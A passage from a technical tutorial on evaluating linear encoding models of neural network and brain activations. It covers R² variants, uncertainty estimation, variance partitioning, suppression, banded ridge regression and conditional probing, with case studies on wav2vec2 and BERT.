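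Feghhi and colleagues prefer R² because it can be read as a fraction of the variance, which makes it easier to calculate how much one feature set explains beyond another. Their version compares the model's errors on the test data with those of a baseline that always predicts the mean of the fitting data. A researcher could use this baseline without seeing the test data, whose mean is unknown when the model is fitted.

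Researchers must also decide how to handle negative scores. Feghhi and colleagues set them to zero before averaging over voxels, so that a few noisy voxels would not dominate. But this can give a model with no predictive power a positive average. For example, if two voxels score 0.1 and −0.1, the correction raises their average from 0 to 0.05. Nastase also points out that strongly negative scores help detect mistakes in the fitting procedure, and he asks how many voxels the correction affects.

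### Combining the scores of many units

In the two-unit layer discussed earlier, one property won clearly on the pooled score, which adds up squared errors across units, but only tied on the unit average, the mean of the units' separate R² scores. If vⱼ is the variance of unit j and R²ⱼ its score, then

pooled R² = Σ vⱼR²ⱼ / Σ vⱼ

so the pooled score weights each unit by its variance. This can even reverse a ranking.

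Suppose a layer has one unit with a variance of 900 and 99 units with a variance of 1. Set A explains 90 percent of the variance of the large unit and nothing else. Set B explains 60 percent of the variance of every small unit and none of the large one. The total variance is 999, so the scores are:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled R² | 810 / 999 ≈ 0.81 | 59.4 / 999 ≈ 0.06 |
| Average over units | 0.9 / 100 = 0.009 | 59.4 / 100 = 0.594 |

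Set A has a much higher pooled score than set B but a much lower average. A researcher who reported only one of these numbers could honestly defend whichever conclusion it supported.

Transformers do contain such units. In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three "rogue" dimensions often dominate measures of similarity between activations in language models such as GPT-2 and BERT. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues found a handful of activations up to 100,000 times larger than others. These occur in a few fixed units and only at certain tokens, often the first token of a text, and their values barely depend on the text's content. In such a layer, a single feature that marks the first token could explain most of the pooled variance, so leaving first tokens out of the sample could change the ranking of the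 feature sets.

The unit average also has a weakness, because it depends on how the activity is distributed over units. Replacing the 100 units with 100 equal mixtures of them (a rotation) would lose no information and leave the pooled score unchanged. But if the original units and their prediction errors are uncorrelated, each mixture gets the same share of the large unit's variance, and set A's unit average rises from 0.009 to 0.81.

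Which score to use depends on the purpose. The pooled score measures how close the predicted rows of X are to the actual ones, and the average measures how well the features predict a typical unit. Reporting both, along with the pooled score after leaving out the largest units, shows whether a ranking depends on a few dimensions. It also helps to specify how the score is calculated. Shen and colleagues, for example, define unexplained variance as a ratio of two sums of squares, but do not specify whether the sums run over all the units together or over one unit at a time.

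### Estimating the uncertainty

A small difference between two feature sets may be an accident of the recordings. To test how much the choice of frames mattered, Shen and colleagues repeated the analysis with 10 other random samples for wav2vec2 and BERT. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the differences in unexplained variance were less than 0.002 wide, so with this many rows, choosing different frames hardly changes the result. But all the samples came from the same recordings and speakers, so the intervals don't measure how much the differences would vary with other speakers or books.

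To estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two feature sets' scores, a researcher can resample whole speakers, a procedure called a cluster bootstrap. The researcher draws speakers at random from the test data, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original set, then computes the difference in scores on the drawn speakers' frames. After several thousand draws, the range covering the middle 95 percent of the differences is a 95 percent confidence interval. For written text, the researcher would resample whole documents. This version keeps the fitted models fixed, while a fuller one would also resample the fitting data and refit the models each time.

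Treating frames as independent can make the uncertainty look much too small. If m frames come from each utterance and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then n frames carry about as much information about the average error as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 15 test frames per utterance and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 8. A test set of 46,000 frames then carries about as much information as 5,750 independent frames, and the true standard error is 2.8 times the one calculated by ignoring the correlation.

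Feghhi and colleagues used t-tests on the errors for individual sentences, words or brain images, and acknowledged that correlations among these errors produce too many significant differences. This bias doesn't threaten their main conclusions, because these rest on finding no significant improvement, for instance when they added the untrained GPT2-XL to sentence length and position.

Researchers use a similar method to check whether a score could arise by chance. Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe shuffling the predictions many times and recomputing R² each time, which shows what scores to expect when predictions and activity are unrelated. If neighbouring rows are correlated, the researcher should shuffle them in blocks.

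### The noise ceiling and what remains unexplained

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte treat each measurement of brain activity as a true pattern plus noise that differs from one repetition to the next. If the true responses have a variance of S across inputs and the noise has a variance of N, a model that predicts the true responses perfectly still makes errors with a variance of N, so the noise ceiling is

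highest possible R² = S / (S + N)

Researchers estimate the noise ceiling, S/(S + N), where S is the signal variance and N is the noise variance, by presenting the same inputs more than once. If the noise is independent between repetitions, the correlation between two repetitions equals this ratio. Averaging over r repetitions divides the noise variance by r and raises the ceiling. If S is 1 and N is 3, the ceiling is 0.25 for single measurements, 0.67 for averages over 6 repetitions and 0.94 for averages over 47.

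In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) compared the object information in artificial networks with that in recordings from macaque visual cortex. They averaged the recordings over 47 repetitions for most recording sites and over 6 for individual neurons. Matching the networks to the noise and number of sites in the recordings changed their results dramatically, and they believe some earlier comparisons without these corrections were misleading.

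Many researchers divide a model's R² by the ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.25, an R² of 0.2 means the model explains 80 percent of the explainable variance. This calculation is valid only if the noise in the test data is unpredictable from the fitting data. Randomly splitting slowly changing brain data violates that condition, so a model can approach the ceiling partly by predicting noise.

For an artificial network without added randomness, the ceiling on explained variance is 1. A score may fall below that because the features lack information, the mapping is too simple or there are too few data, and a researcher can partly tell these causes apart.

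The amount of data is the easiest factor to check. The researcher fits the same model on a quarter, half and all of the fitting data and compares the held-out scores. If the score has levelled off, more data of the same kind will not help much. If it is still rising, the comparison may favour whichever feature set needs less data, and the ranking could change with a larger sample.

To check whether the features are missing information, a researcher can compare activations for inputs that have identical features. No function, linear or not, can predict different activations from the same row of Y. If 70 percent of a layer's variance comes from differences between frames of the same word, a model that uses only features of whole words, such as the grammatical ones, can explain at most the remaining 30 percent. Exact repeats are rare with continuous features, so the researcher can only compare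 inputs whose features are close.

Suppose this limit is 0.3, but the linear model's score levels off at 0.1 as data is added. The features then distinguish inputs that the network also treats differently, but the activations are not weighted sums of those features. A nonlinear mapping, or the same information in another form, might explain more of the variance.

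## Separating the contributions of correlated feature sets

Suppose phonetic features explain 0.40 of the variance in a layer's activations and grammatical features explain 0.35. These scores don't show whether the layer tracks phones, grammar or both, because the two are correlated in ordinary speech. In English, for example, almost all words that begin with the voiced "th" sound are function words, such as "the", "this" and "they". Whether a unit responds to that sound or to function words, both feature sets will explain part of its activity.

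Schultheiß, Oota and colleagues (2025) give an example from brain imaging in *Comparing Variance Partitioning and the Residual Method for Interpreting Brain Recordings*. When people read stories in a scanner, features that describe the meanings of the words predict activity in visual cortex, a region not known for processing meaning. Different words also look different on the screen, so features meant to capture meaning can predict responses to the words' appearance.

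### Unique and shared variance

To find out how much two feature sets overlap, a researcher fits three models: one on set A, one on set B, and a joint model on the columns of both. This is called variance partitioning, and the rest is subtraction:

unique to A = R²_AB − R²_B

unique to B = R²_AB − R²_A

shared = R²_A + R²_B − R²_AB

The unique variance of A is what the joint model loses when the researcher removes A from it. If the joint model in the speech example reaches 0.50, the phonetic features have a unique part of 0.15, the grammatical features have 0.10, and the shared part is 0.25. The three parts add up to 0.50. But the same separate scores are compatible with very different joint scores:

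| Joint R² | Unique to phonetic features | Unique to grammatical features | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 |

In the first row, grammar explains no variance beyond what phones explain, and in the last, the two models explain entirely different variance. The separate scores alone would put phones slightly ahead of grammar in all three cases.

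Two fits are enough to estimate the variance that one feature set uniquely explains. *Local learning is all you need* (Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig, 2026) tests whether the top-down layers of a vision network predict human brain responses that its bottom-up layers miss, by subtracting the R² of the bottom-up layers from the R² of all the layers together. A full partition of m feature sets requires 2^m − 1 fits and produces as many parts, so three sets need 7 fits and 22 sets would need more than four million.

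Some researchers partition squared correlations instead of R², as in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026). Squaring turns a negative correlation into a positive score unless the researcher restores the sign.

### Why shared variance favours neither hypothesis

Suppose a phonetic feature a and a grammatical feature b each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If a unit's activation equals a, then a explains all of its variance, b explains 0.8² = 0.64, and the joint model explains all of it. The unique part of a is 0.36, that of b is 0, and the shared part is 0.64. If the activation equals b instead, the unique parts swap, but the shared part is still 0.64.

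Both hypotheses therefore predict the same shared variance, and observing it does not change the odds between them. Their predictions differ only in the variance unique to each feature set. Dividing the shared variance in proportion to the separate scores, or giving all of it to the better-scoring set, would add an assumption that the data don't support.

Unique variance is better evidence, but it can also mislead when the features are imperfect measurements. Suppose a unit follows the loudness of a sound, and two feature sets each contain a loudness reading from a different microphone. Each reading adds an independent error with the same variance as the loudness itself. Either reading alone explains half of the unit's variance. Averaging the two reduces the error, so together they explain two thirds. Each reading therefore uniquely explains one sixth of the variance, even though both measure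 the same property and the unit responds to nothing else.

### Three rival accounts of scene-selective areas

In the human brain, the parahippocampal place area, the retrosplenial complex and the occipital place area respond more strongly to places than to objects. Neuroscientists have disagreed about which scene features these areas represent. Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, compared three proposals using fMRI data from four people who viewed 1,386 photographs of natural scenes. They fitted the models on 1,260 photographs and tested them on the other 126.

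The first feature set had nine columns for Fourier power, which measures how much fine and coarse detail an image contains at each orientation. The second had five columns for the distance to the main objects in the scene, as judged by human raters. The third had 19 columns for categories of objects and scenery, such as buildings, sky and land mammals. Lescroart and colleagues used ordinary regression without a penalty, because a penalty makes the partition harder to interpret and they had plenty of data for so few columns.

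When the models were scored separately, object categories scored highest in the parahippocampal and occipital areas. In the retrosplenial complex, the difference between categories and distance wasn't statistically significant. But most of the variance explained in these areas was shared by all three models, and only the object categories explained any unique variance.

Lescroart and colleagues concluded that there was no good basis for favouring any of the three accounts. Although the category labels had the best scores and the only unique part, their lead varied from person to person, and they had more columns than the other two sets put together. The unique part shows that the labels carry something that these particular measures of Fourier power and distance lack. As with the microphones, a better measure of distance might have carried it too.

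The method did separate the hypotheses elsewhere in the brain. In the primary visual cortex, only Fourier power explained unique variance, and in an area that responds to faces, only object categories did. This agrees with what neuroscientists already knew about both areas. The partition also helped explain why the category model's weights oddly suggested that the primary visual cortex responds to fruit and vegetables.

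The correlations behind the shared variance were small on average, with a mean size of 0.11 between columns of different sets. But the columns that mattered for scene-selective areas were more strongly correlated. For example, the label "sky" had a correlation of 0.39 with one of the far-distance columns, and distant scenes tended to contain fine horizontal detail, possibly because of the horizon. Lescroart and colleagues checked this explanation by simulating 761 voxels. When they gave the simulated voxels partly random weights, every feature set explained unique variance. When they used the weights estimated from the real voxels, most of the variance was shared. A low average correlation between two feature sets therefore does not guarantee that their contributions can be separated.

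A feature may affect activity even when it explains no unique variance. Nasr and Tootell had earlier found that the parahippocampal area responds more to images filtered to contain horizontal and vertical detail than to images with oblique detail, and that the same is true of simple shapes, which have no scene category or distance. Fourier power should therefore have explained some unique variance in responses to photographs, but Lescroart and colleagues found none. They suggest that their partition may have counted this variance as shared, or that the result for artificial images may not extend to natural ones.

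They recommend choosing new photographs in which the rival features are less correlated but still vary over their natural range. They advise against filtering features out of the photographs, because a nonlinear visual system can respond to a filtered image in ways that don't carry over to natural ones. Testing an artificial network on new inputs requires no scanner time, so a researcher can search a large speech collection for frames in which unusual phones occur in a given grammatical role, and oversample them.

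### Negative shared variance

Researchers often draw a partition as a Venn diagram, where each circle represents the variance explained by one set and the overlap represents the shared part. The shared part can be negative, which the diagram can't show because an area can't be negative.

Suppose a unit's activation is x = a − b, where a and b have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Then

variance of x = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

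covariance of x and a = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

R² from a = 0.2² / (0.4 × 1) = 0.1

By symmetry, b also explains 0.1. Together, the two features predict x exactly, so the joint R² is 1. Each feature's unique part is 0.9, and the shared part is 0.1 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.8.

Most of the variation in a is shared with b and cancels out in x, so a alone is a poor predictor. When the regression also includes b, it can subtract the shared part and keep the difference, which is what the unit responds to. Statisticians call this suppression.

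*Variance explained by different model components does not behave like a Venn diagram* (Xiang, Mur and Diedrichsen, 2025) gives a numerical example in which one predictor explains half of the variance, the other explains none, and the two together explain all of it. Speech could produce these numbers if a unit responds to how high a speaker's pitch is compared with that speaker's average, and pitch varies as much between speakers as within them. Pitch alone then explains half of the unit's variance, because it also varies between speakers in ways that don't affect the unit. The speaker's average pitch explains nothing alone, but a model with both predictors can subtract the average from the pitch and predict the unit perfectly. The average pitch therefore has a unique part of 0.5, and the shared part is −0.5.

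A shared part of zero is also easy to misread. For two single features that have correlations r_a and r_b with the activation and ρ with each other,

shared = ρ × [2 r_a r_b − ρ(r_a² + r_b²)] / (1 − ρ²)

The variance shared by two features is zero when their correlation ρ is zero, but also when ρ = 2 r_a r_b / (r_a² + r_b²), where r_a and r_b are the features' correlations with the activity. If r_a is 0.6 and r_b is 0.3, this happens at ρ = 0.8. The features then explain 0.36 and 0.09 of the variance separately and 0.45 together, just as uncorrelated features would.

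Xiang and colleagues calculate that suppression occurs in half of all possible combinations of the three correlations. This fraction counts mathematical possibilities, so it is weak evidence of how often suppression occurs in real data. They conclude that the variance a predictor explains depends on which others are in the model, so researchers can't treat variance as a fixed quantity to divide among predictors.

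Even a positive shared part may hide some suppression. Daube, Giordano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitatively comparing predictive models with the Partial Information Decomposition*, distinguish redundancy, which either model can predict alone, from synergy, which requires both. The shared part behaves like redundancy minus synergy. A value of 0.25 could therefore mean 0.25 of redundancy and no synergy, or 0.35 of redundancy and 0.10 of synergy. Each set's unique part also includes the synergy.

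Partial information decomposition separately estimates redundancy, synergy and each model's unique information. Daube and colleagues apply it to the predictions of already fitted models, so they need no joint fit and the models don't have to be linear. The results depend on which of several proposed definitions of redundancy is used. In recordings of the brain's magnetic fields during speech, Daube and colleagues compared phonetic features with a description of the sound's frequencies and their changes. The phonetic model had no unique predictive power. The acoustic model captured nearly everything the phonetic model predicted, and also predicted some of the activity that the phonetic model missed.

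A simpler check for suppression compares each joint fit with the separate fits. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) applies this check to weights. In one analysis of a speech model, the weight on a phrase's frequency was probably negative when frequency was the only predictor, but more likely positive than negative once the phrase's predictability was included. Two other suspicious results from the same model didn't show this disagreement, so suppression couldn't explain them.

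How much suppression matters also depends on the conclusion being drawn. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) acknowledges that suppression probably inflates its estimates of what rival vision models add to its own model. Those estimates were already very small, so correcting them would only strengthen the conclusion that the rivals add little. A large unique contribution would need more scrutiny, because suppression could have inflated it.

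Held-out data can produce another kind of negative value. If the joint model overfits, its score may fall below that of a model with fewer features. Suppose the joint score in the speech example were 0.38 instead of 0.50. The grammatical features would then have a unique part of −0.02, and the shared part would be 0.37, which is more than the 0.35 that grammar explains in total. This negative value comes from overfitting, not from how the features relate to the activations, so the researcher needs more data or a better penalty.

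### Families of models

Xiang and colleagues instead propose fitting every combination of feature sets and checking which sets appear in the combinations that best account for the data. The tutorial *Component inference and model families*, from a software package for analysing patterns of brain activity, shows the steps. For two feature sets, A and B, there are four models: an empty model, A alone, B alone, and A with B. The researcher computes the likelihood of the data under each model, subtracts a penalty for the number of fitted components, and converts the results into probabilities, treating the four models as equally plausible beforehand. The probability that a feature set is present is the sum of the probabilities of the models that contain it.

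For example, if the probabilities are 0 for the empty model, 0.60 for A alone, 0.05 for B alone and 0.35 for the two together, then the probability that A is present is 0.60 + 0.35 = 0.95, and the probability that B is present is 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.40. This works in principle even when the sets are correlated, because it doesn't require dividing a total variance between them.

In a poster about the same work, Xiang and colleagues tested several procedures on simulated brain data with known components. Judging a component by how well it does alone led to false positives, because an absent component can correlate with a present one. Judging a component by the effect of removing it failed when the data contained only an interaction of A and B, such as a response to particular pairings of object and colour, and the candidate models also included A and B. Removing the interaction from the full model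 made little difference because the other components could partly replace it, so the procedure missed the only component present. Averaging over the family of models, weighted by each model's probability, was more reliable, as was choosing the best model for the whole group of simulated participants.

In one of the tutorial's examples, the data contain a strong pattern that none of the models include, and the analysis gives a false positive for component A. Adding the missing pattern to every model corrects the error. Because of the tutorial's penalty, a useless component still gets a probability of about 0.27, so the analysis can never come close to ruling it out.

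For artificial networks, it may be better to ask how much a feature set improves the prediction than whether the set is present. Likelihoods become more decisive with more rows, so a researcher with 200,000 rows can be almost certain that a set is present even if it improves the prediction by a tiny amount. The joint and separate R² scores show the size of the improvement directly.

### Banded ridge regression

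A joint model fitted by ordinary ridge regression has one penalty for all its weights. This is a poor compromise when one set has 40 informative columns and another has thousands of weak ones. Banded ridge regression gives each set its own penalty. For two sets, it minimises

sum of squared errors + λ_A × (sum of squared weights on A) + λ_B × (sum of squared weights on B)

and the researcher chooses λ_A and λ_B by cross-validation. Raising the penalty on a set has the same effect as shrinking the scale of its features, so the data now determine the relative scales of the sets, which the researcher would otherwise have to assume.

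If a feature set doesn't help prediction, cross-validation gives it a very large penalty, which shrinks its weights almost to zero. Dupré la Tour and colleagues show that banded ridge regression selects feature sets in this way, and that the selection can differ between voxels. They describe an earlier experiment in which people watched films. Object and action features predicted activity in low-level visual areas when used alone. When motion features were added to the model, banded ridge regression dropped the object and action features in those areas, dropped the motion features in areas that respond to meaning, and kept both sets elsewhere.

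In another dataset, they modelled 85,483 voxels with 22 feature sets and measured how many sets each model effectively used. For most of the well-predicted voxels, this number was between 2.4 and 10.3 when all the sets shared one penalty, and between 1.0 and 3.7 when each set had its own. The model with separate penalties also predicted held-out responses better.

Variance partitioning is impractical with 22 sets, so Dupré la Tour and colleagues divide the R² of one joint model instead. The joint prediction x̂ is a sum of one part per set, x̂_A + x̂_B + …, where each part uses the weights from the joint fit. If the activations x have a mean of zero, the share of set A is

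Σ x̂_A(2x − x̂) / Σ x²

The sets' shares add up to R². For the unit x = a − b, the joint prediction is perfect and each feature gets a share of 0.5. This is easier to interpret than unique parts of 0.9 each and an overlap of −0.8. But in the pitch example, pitch gets a share of 1 and the speaker's average pitch gets 0, although removing the average from the model halves its R².

Shares can also be negative. Dupré la Tour and colleagues give an example with two uncorrelated variables, u and v, each with a variance of 1, and a target equal to v. The features u − v and −u + 2v add up to the target, and their shares are −1 and 2. The researchers suggest merging or removing feature sets when this happens. In their 22-set analysis, any negative shares were very small.

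Another option is the Shapley value, which *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) uses alongside unique variance. A set's Shapley value is the explained variance it adds, averaged over every order in which the sets could enter the model. In the speech example, the phonetic features add 0.40 if they enter first and 0.15 if they enter second, for an average of 0.275. The grammatical features average 0.225. With two sets, each set's value is its unique part plus half of the shared part.

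These methods all use a rule to assign the shared variance to feature sets. The Shapley value splits it evenly. Banded ridge regression tends to give it to the set that predicts better, and if two sets are identical, the outcome may depend on details such as where the search for the penalties began. Preferring fewer sets is sensible for prediction, but a set's large share in such a model isn't evidence against another set that the penalty suppressed. To judge the suppressed set, a researcher still needs to know how well it predicts alone and how much prediction worsens when each set is left out.

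### Removing, shuffling and regressing out

When Shen and colleagues remove a feature set from their models of speech and text transformers, they refit the weights. The remaining features can then explain any variance they share with the removed set, so the drop in R² is the removed set's unique variance.

Shuffling keeps the columns but assigns their rows to the wrong inputs. If the researcher shuffles one set in the test data without refitting, R² generally falls by more than the set's unique variance, because the model still uses weights fitted to the unshuffled features. In the example x = a − b, removing b lowers R² from 1 to 0.1. Shuffling b lowers it to −4, because the errors have a variance of 2 and the activation has a variance of 0.4. The shuffled rows also contain combinations that may never occur, such as a word paired with a middle vowel it doesn't have.

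A researcher can also shuffle the columns first and then refit the model. With enough data, the shuffled columns get weights near zero, so the result is close to that of removing them. The number of columns stays the same, which helps when feature sets differ in size. Lescroart and colleagues estimated chance scores this way, shuffling the features across photographs 10,000 times and repeating the whole analysis each time.

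In the residual method, the researcher predicts the columns of A from those of B, subtracts the predictions, and uses the residuals to predict the activations. These residuals have no linear relation to B. With ordinary regression, their R² on the fitting data equals the unique variance of A. In the earlier example, where the unit followed a and b had a correlation of 0.8 with a, the residual a − 0.8b again explains 0.36 of the variance.

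The equality does not hold if the first step has a penalty. Suppose the penalty halves the weight from 0.8 to 0.4 and the unit follows b alone, so a should add no explained variance. The residual a − 0.4b still has a covariance of 0.4 with b and a variance of 0.52, so it explains 0.4² / 0.52, or about 31 percent, of the unit's variance.

Schultheiß and colleagues compared variance partitioning with the residual method, using either ridge or ordinary regression in the residual method's first step. In simulations where the unique variance was known, partitioning slightly overestimated it and the residual method tended to underestimate it, with larger errors for the ridge version. They then applied the methods to data from the readers whose visual cortex seemed to respond to meaning. Controlling for 26 features that counted the letters on the screen removed most of the apparent effect with every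 method. When they instead controlled for 4,028 features describing visual motion, partitioning left the least variance to the semantic features and the ridge version of the residual method left the most.

They take the lower value as the better one because they assume that visual cortex doesn't represent meaning. That assumption is plausible, but it makes the brain data a weaker test than the simulations. The study also covers only two feature sets at a time. But its results match the algebra on the main risk, which is that a penalised first step leaves shared information behind. Partitioning avoids that step, so it is the safer default.

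### Conditional probing

Decoding probes have a similar problem when two sources of information overlap. A researcher may want to know whether a layer of a language model contains information about parts of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. The usual approach is to train one probe on the layer and another on a baseline, such as word embeddings, and subtract the second score from the first. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out a flaw in this approach. Suppose a layer encodes part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb. Most words aren't ambiguous, so the layer would score below the baseline even though it contains information the baseline lacks.

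Conditional probing trains one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the layer. The difference between their scores measures what the layer adds to the baseline. Unique variance is calculated with the same kind of subtraction. If the layer scored 0.40, the baseline 0.35 and both together 0.50, the usual comparison of the layer with the baseline would give a difference of 0.05, while conditional probing would give 0.15.

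Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on ELMo, a language model with a context-free input layer and two contextual layers above it. They scored the probes in bits of usable information, meaning information that a probe of the chosen kind can extract. Information about parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second under the usual comparison, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 under the conditional one. In the 12-layer transformer RoBERTa, information that the input layer lacked persisted into deeper layers, while information that the input layer already had faded. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the input layer did not change the pattern across RoBERTa's layers.

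Partitioning an encoding model's variance compares how well two descriptions of the input predict one layer, whereas conditional probing compares how well two sources predict one description, so its result doesn't rank descriptions. The baseline source doesn't have to come from a network. If it consists of phonetic features, conditional probing measures whether a speech layer contains grammatical information that those features don't provide. It can detect such information even if grammar explains almost no unique variance in the layer.

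## Results from speech and text transformers

Shen and colleagues compared five feature sets by their unique variance. Their recordings come from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks.

| Feature set | Contents | Changes with each |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustics | 25 measurements of the sound, such as pitch, loudness and vocal-tract resonances | 20-millisecond slice |
| Phonetics | Estimated probability of each phone | Frame |
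| Speaker | One column per speaker | Speaker |
| Syntax | Part of speech, grammatical relation, depth in the syntax tree, total tree depth, position in the sentence, number of words | Word or utterance |
| Lexicon | A fastText embedding with 100 dimensions | Word |

A fastText embedding is a list of numbers representing a word, learned from the words that occur near it and from pieces of its spelling. It is static, meaning the word has the same embedding in every sentence.

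The researchers fitted the full model and its reduced versions to every layer of three variants of wav2vec2. One had only its original training on unlabelled audio, and the other two were also tuned (trained further), one for speech recognition and one for speaker identification. Their main text network was BERT.

### Speakers and sounds in wav2vec2

Decoding probes make speaker identity look prominent in the original wav2vec2, especially at the end of the network. The table gives the probes' balanced accuracy at several layers, where layer 0 is the input to the first transformer layer.

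| Layer | Speaker | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.7% | 39.9% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 55.6% |
| 6 | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| 9 | 63.6% | 70.3% |
| 12 | 94.5% | 46.3% |

The encoding model gives a different order of feature sets. At every layer, including the twelfth, removing the acoustic features raises the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker columns does. Removing the phonetic features also raises it more than removing the speaker columns. Shen and colleagues plot these scores as curves without listing the values, so the order of the sets is clearer than the size of the differences.

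A probe can reach high accuracy on a property that explains little variance, because the probe pools weak evidence from many units. Suppose two speakers are equally common, and each of 768 units has a variance of 1, with an average activation of 0.1 for one speaker and −0.1 for the other. Speaker identity then explains 1 percent of the variance. If the remaining variation is normally distributed and independent between units, a linear probe on all 768 units identifies the speaker correctly 99.7 percent of the time. Real units are correlated, so pooling usually helps less than in this example.

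Shen and colleagues divide each speaker's frames between the fitting and test data, so the model has already estimated an average activation for every speaker in the test data. The variance explained by the speaker columns therefore includes the effects of anything that stays constant across one person's recordings, including the microphone and the room. The test can't show whether a relation between voices and activations holds for new speakers. But this split favours the speaker set, so it can't explain why that set contributes less than acoustics and phonetics.

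Shared variance is a more serious concern. Pitch differs between speakers, so the acoustic features may explain some of the same variance as speaker identity. Measuring each set's contribution by removing it leaves this shared variance out of both scores. To check the overlap, Shen and colleagues tried to predict the speaker from the other features. Accuracy was 6.1 percent with acoustics, 0.8 percent with phonetics and 7.1 percent with both, compared with about 0.4 percent from always guessing the most common speaker. They conclude that the local acoustic features contain almost no speaker characteristics.

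That check is weaker than it looks. With 250 speakers, half of them women, a feature that reveals only the speaker's sex allows just 0.8 percent accuracy in identifying the speaker. Yet the difference between male and female voices could account for much of the speaker-related variance in a layer. Removing both sets together is a better test, because subtracting the two separate losses in explained variance from the joint loss gives the variance that the two sets share and the other sets don't explain. Shen and colleagues plot joint removals but don't calculate this shared variance.

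### How tuning changes the result

Tuning for speech recognition further reduces the contribution of speaker identity. In the upper layers, it also raises the contribution of phonetics and lowers that of acoustics. This fits the task, since the network has to produce the same transcript whoever is speaking. Tuning had the same effect in an extended set of networks that included the speech model HuBERT and larger versions of wav2vec2. A probe can still identify speakers from the top layers of the tuned wav2vec2 with above-baseline accuracy, although speaker identity contributes very little there.

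Tuning for speaker identification reverses the order. From around layer 7, removing acoustics or phonetics barely changes the score. In layers 9 to 12, the full model explains nearly all the variance, but it explains almost none without the speaker columns. Since each speaker column can only add a fixed pattern of activation, the network must produce nearly the same activations for all of a speaker's frames, whatever the sound. Phones remain decodable from these layers, but the differences between them account for a negligible share of the variance.

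This is the clearest result in the study because one feature set accounts for almost everything, but it may not apply to unfamiliar voices. Shen and colleagues tuned the network on the same 100-hour part of LibriSpeech that supplied the frames for the encoding model, so the network had already learned to tell these speakers apart. Another version of wav2vec2, tuned for speaker identification on different recordings, looked much like the original network when they tested it on LibriSpeech.

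They suggest that the unfamiliar recordings or a different tuning procedure could explain this. The tuning procedure is worth checking first because that version comes from the SUPERB benchmark, which normally trains only a small classifier on top of a frozen speech network. If the version's makers froze the network, tuning never changed the activations, and the comparison provides no evidence about new speakers.

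Comparisons between networks have an advantage over comparisons between feature sets because they can hold the features constant. When the same phonetic features explain more unique variance after tuning than before, the number and quality of the feature columns can't explain the increase, since neither has changed. Shen and colleagues consider their comparisons between networks more robust because the ranking of different feature sets partly reflects how many dimensions each set has.

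### Words and grammar in speech and text

Some of the same researchers had argued in 2023 that probes might decode syntax from speech networks only because grammar is correlated with the words. Including both lexical and syntactic features in the encoding model tests this. In BERT, the original wav2vec2 and the version tuned for speech recognition, removing the lexical features lowers explained variance more than removing the syntactic ones. But removing the syntactic features always lowers it too, even when the lexical features remain.

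Both sets contribute more in BERT than in the speech networks. Tuning wav2vec2 for speech recognition raises both contributions, although the full model then explains somewhat less of the variance. RoBERTa and ModernBERT, two later text networks of the same general kind as BERT, give similar results to it.

Shen and colleagues conclude that lexical and syntactic features contribute independently, and that the networks encode syntactic information beyond what lexical features can explain. The first claim is correct if it means that adding the syntactic features improves a linear prediction from these embeddings. The second depends on whether the embeddings capture everything about the words that affects the activations, which they probably don't.

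A full description of word identity would have one column for each word. The regression could then learn a separate average activation for "run", "chair" and every other word that occurs often enough. With 100 numbers per word, it has to approximate thousands of such averages by weighted sums of the same 100 columns. When Shen and colleagues predicted the syntactic features from the embeddings, they got these results on the six features:

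| Syntactic feature | Predicted from fastText |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 62.8% accuracy |
| Grammatical relation | 41.7% accuracy |
| Depth in the syntax tree | R² = 0.030 |
| Position in the sentence | R² = 0.012 |
| Total tree depth | R² = 0.012 |
| Number of words | R² = 0.009 |

As they note, many words occur almost exclusively as one part of speech, so columns for individual words should predict part of speech much better than 62.8 percent. The part-of-speech columns may be adding information about words that the compressed embeddings lack, much as the second microphone did in the loudness example.

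The syntax set includes sentence length and word position, which can be counted without knowing any grammar, so the low scores in the rest of the table don't show that the set is purely grammatical either. BERT adds a vector marking each token's position to its input, so position probably explains some variance in its activations that the embeddings can't. Shen and colleagues remove all six syntactic features together, so their result doesn't separate the effects of length and position from those of grammar.

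In speech networks, labels that cover a whole word can also help predict an activation by indicating which sounds are nearby. The activation depends on those surrounding sounds, while the acoustic and phonetic features describe only the current moment. For example, a frame in a word labelled as a determiner probably has the sounds of "the" or "a" around it. Lexical features can indicate nearby sounds too, especially since fastText uses spelling.

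A stronger test would add columns for common words, phonetic features for neighbouring frames, and a separate feature set for length and position. It could also focus on words such as "run", whose part of speech varies between sentences. If part of speech still explained unique variance for these words, word identity could not be the reason.

Shen and colleagues ruled out, at least in the speaker experiment, that the losses came simply from having fewer columns. They shuffled feature sets instead of removing them and refitted the model. In both the original wav2vec2 and the version tuned for speaker identification, the losses from shuffling closely matched those from removal at every layer, though these runs used a single random seed. The control shows that the loss comes from the alignment between features and activations, but it doesn't distinguish between explanations of why a set aligned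 with the activations.

They recommend reading the whole study as a case study rather than an exhaustive account of these networks, partly because linear regression may miss nonlinear relations and using single frames may give too little weight to structure that spans a long stretch of speech.

### Predicting distances instead of activations

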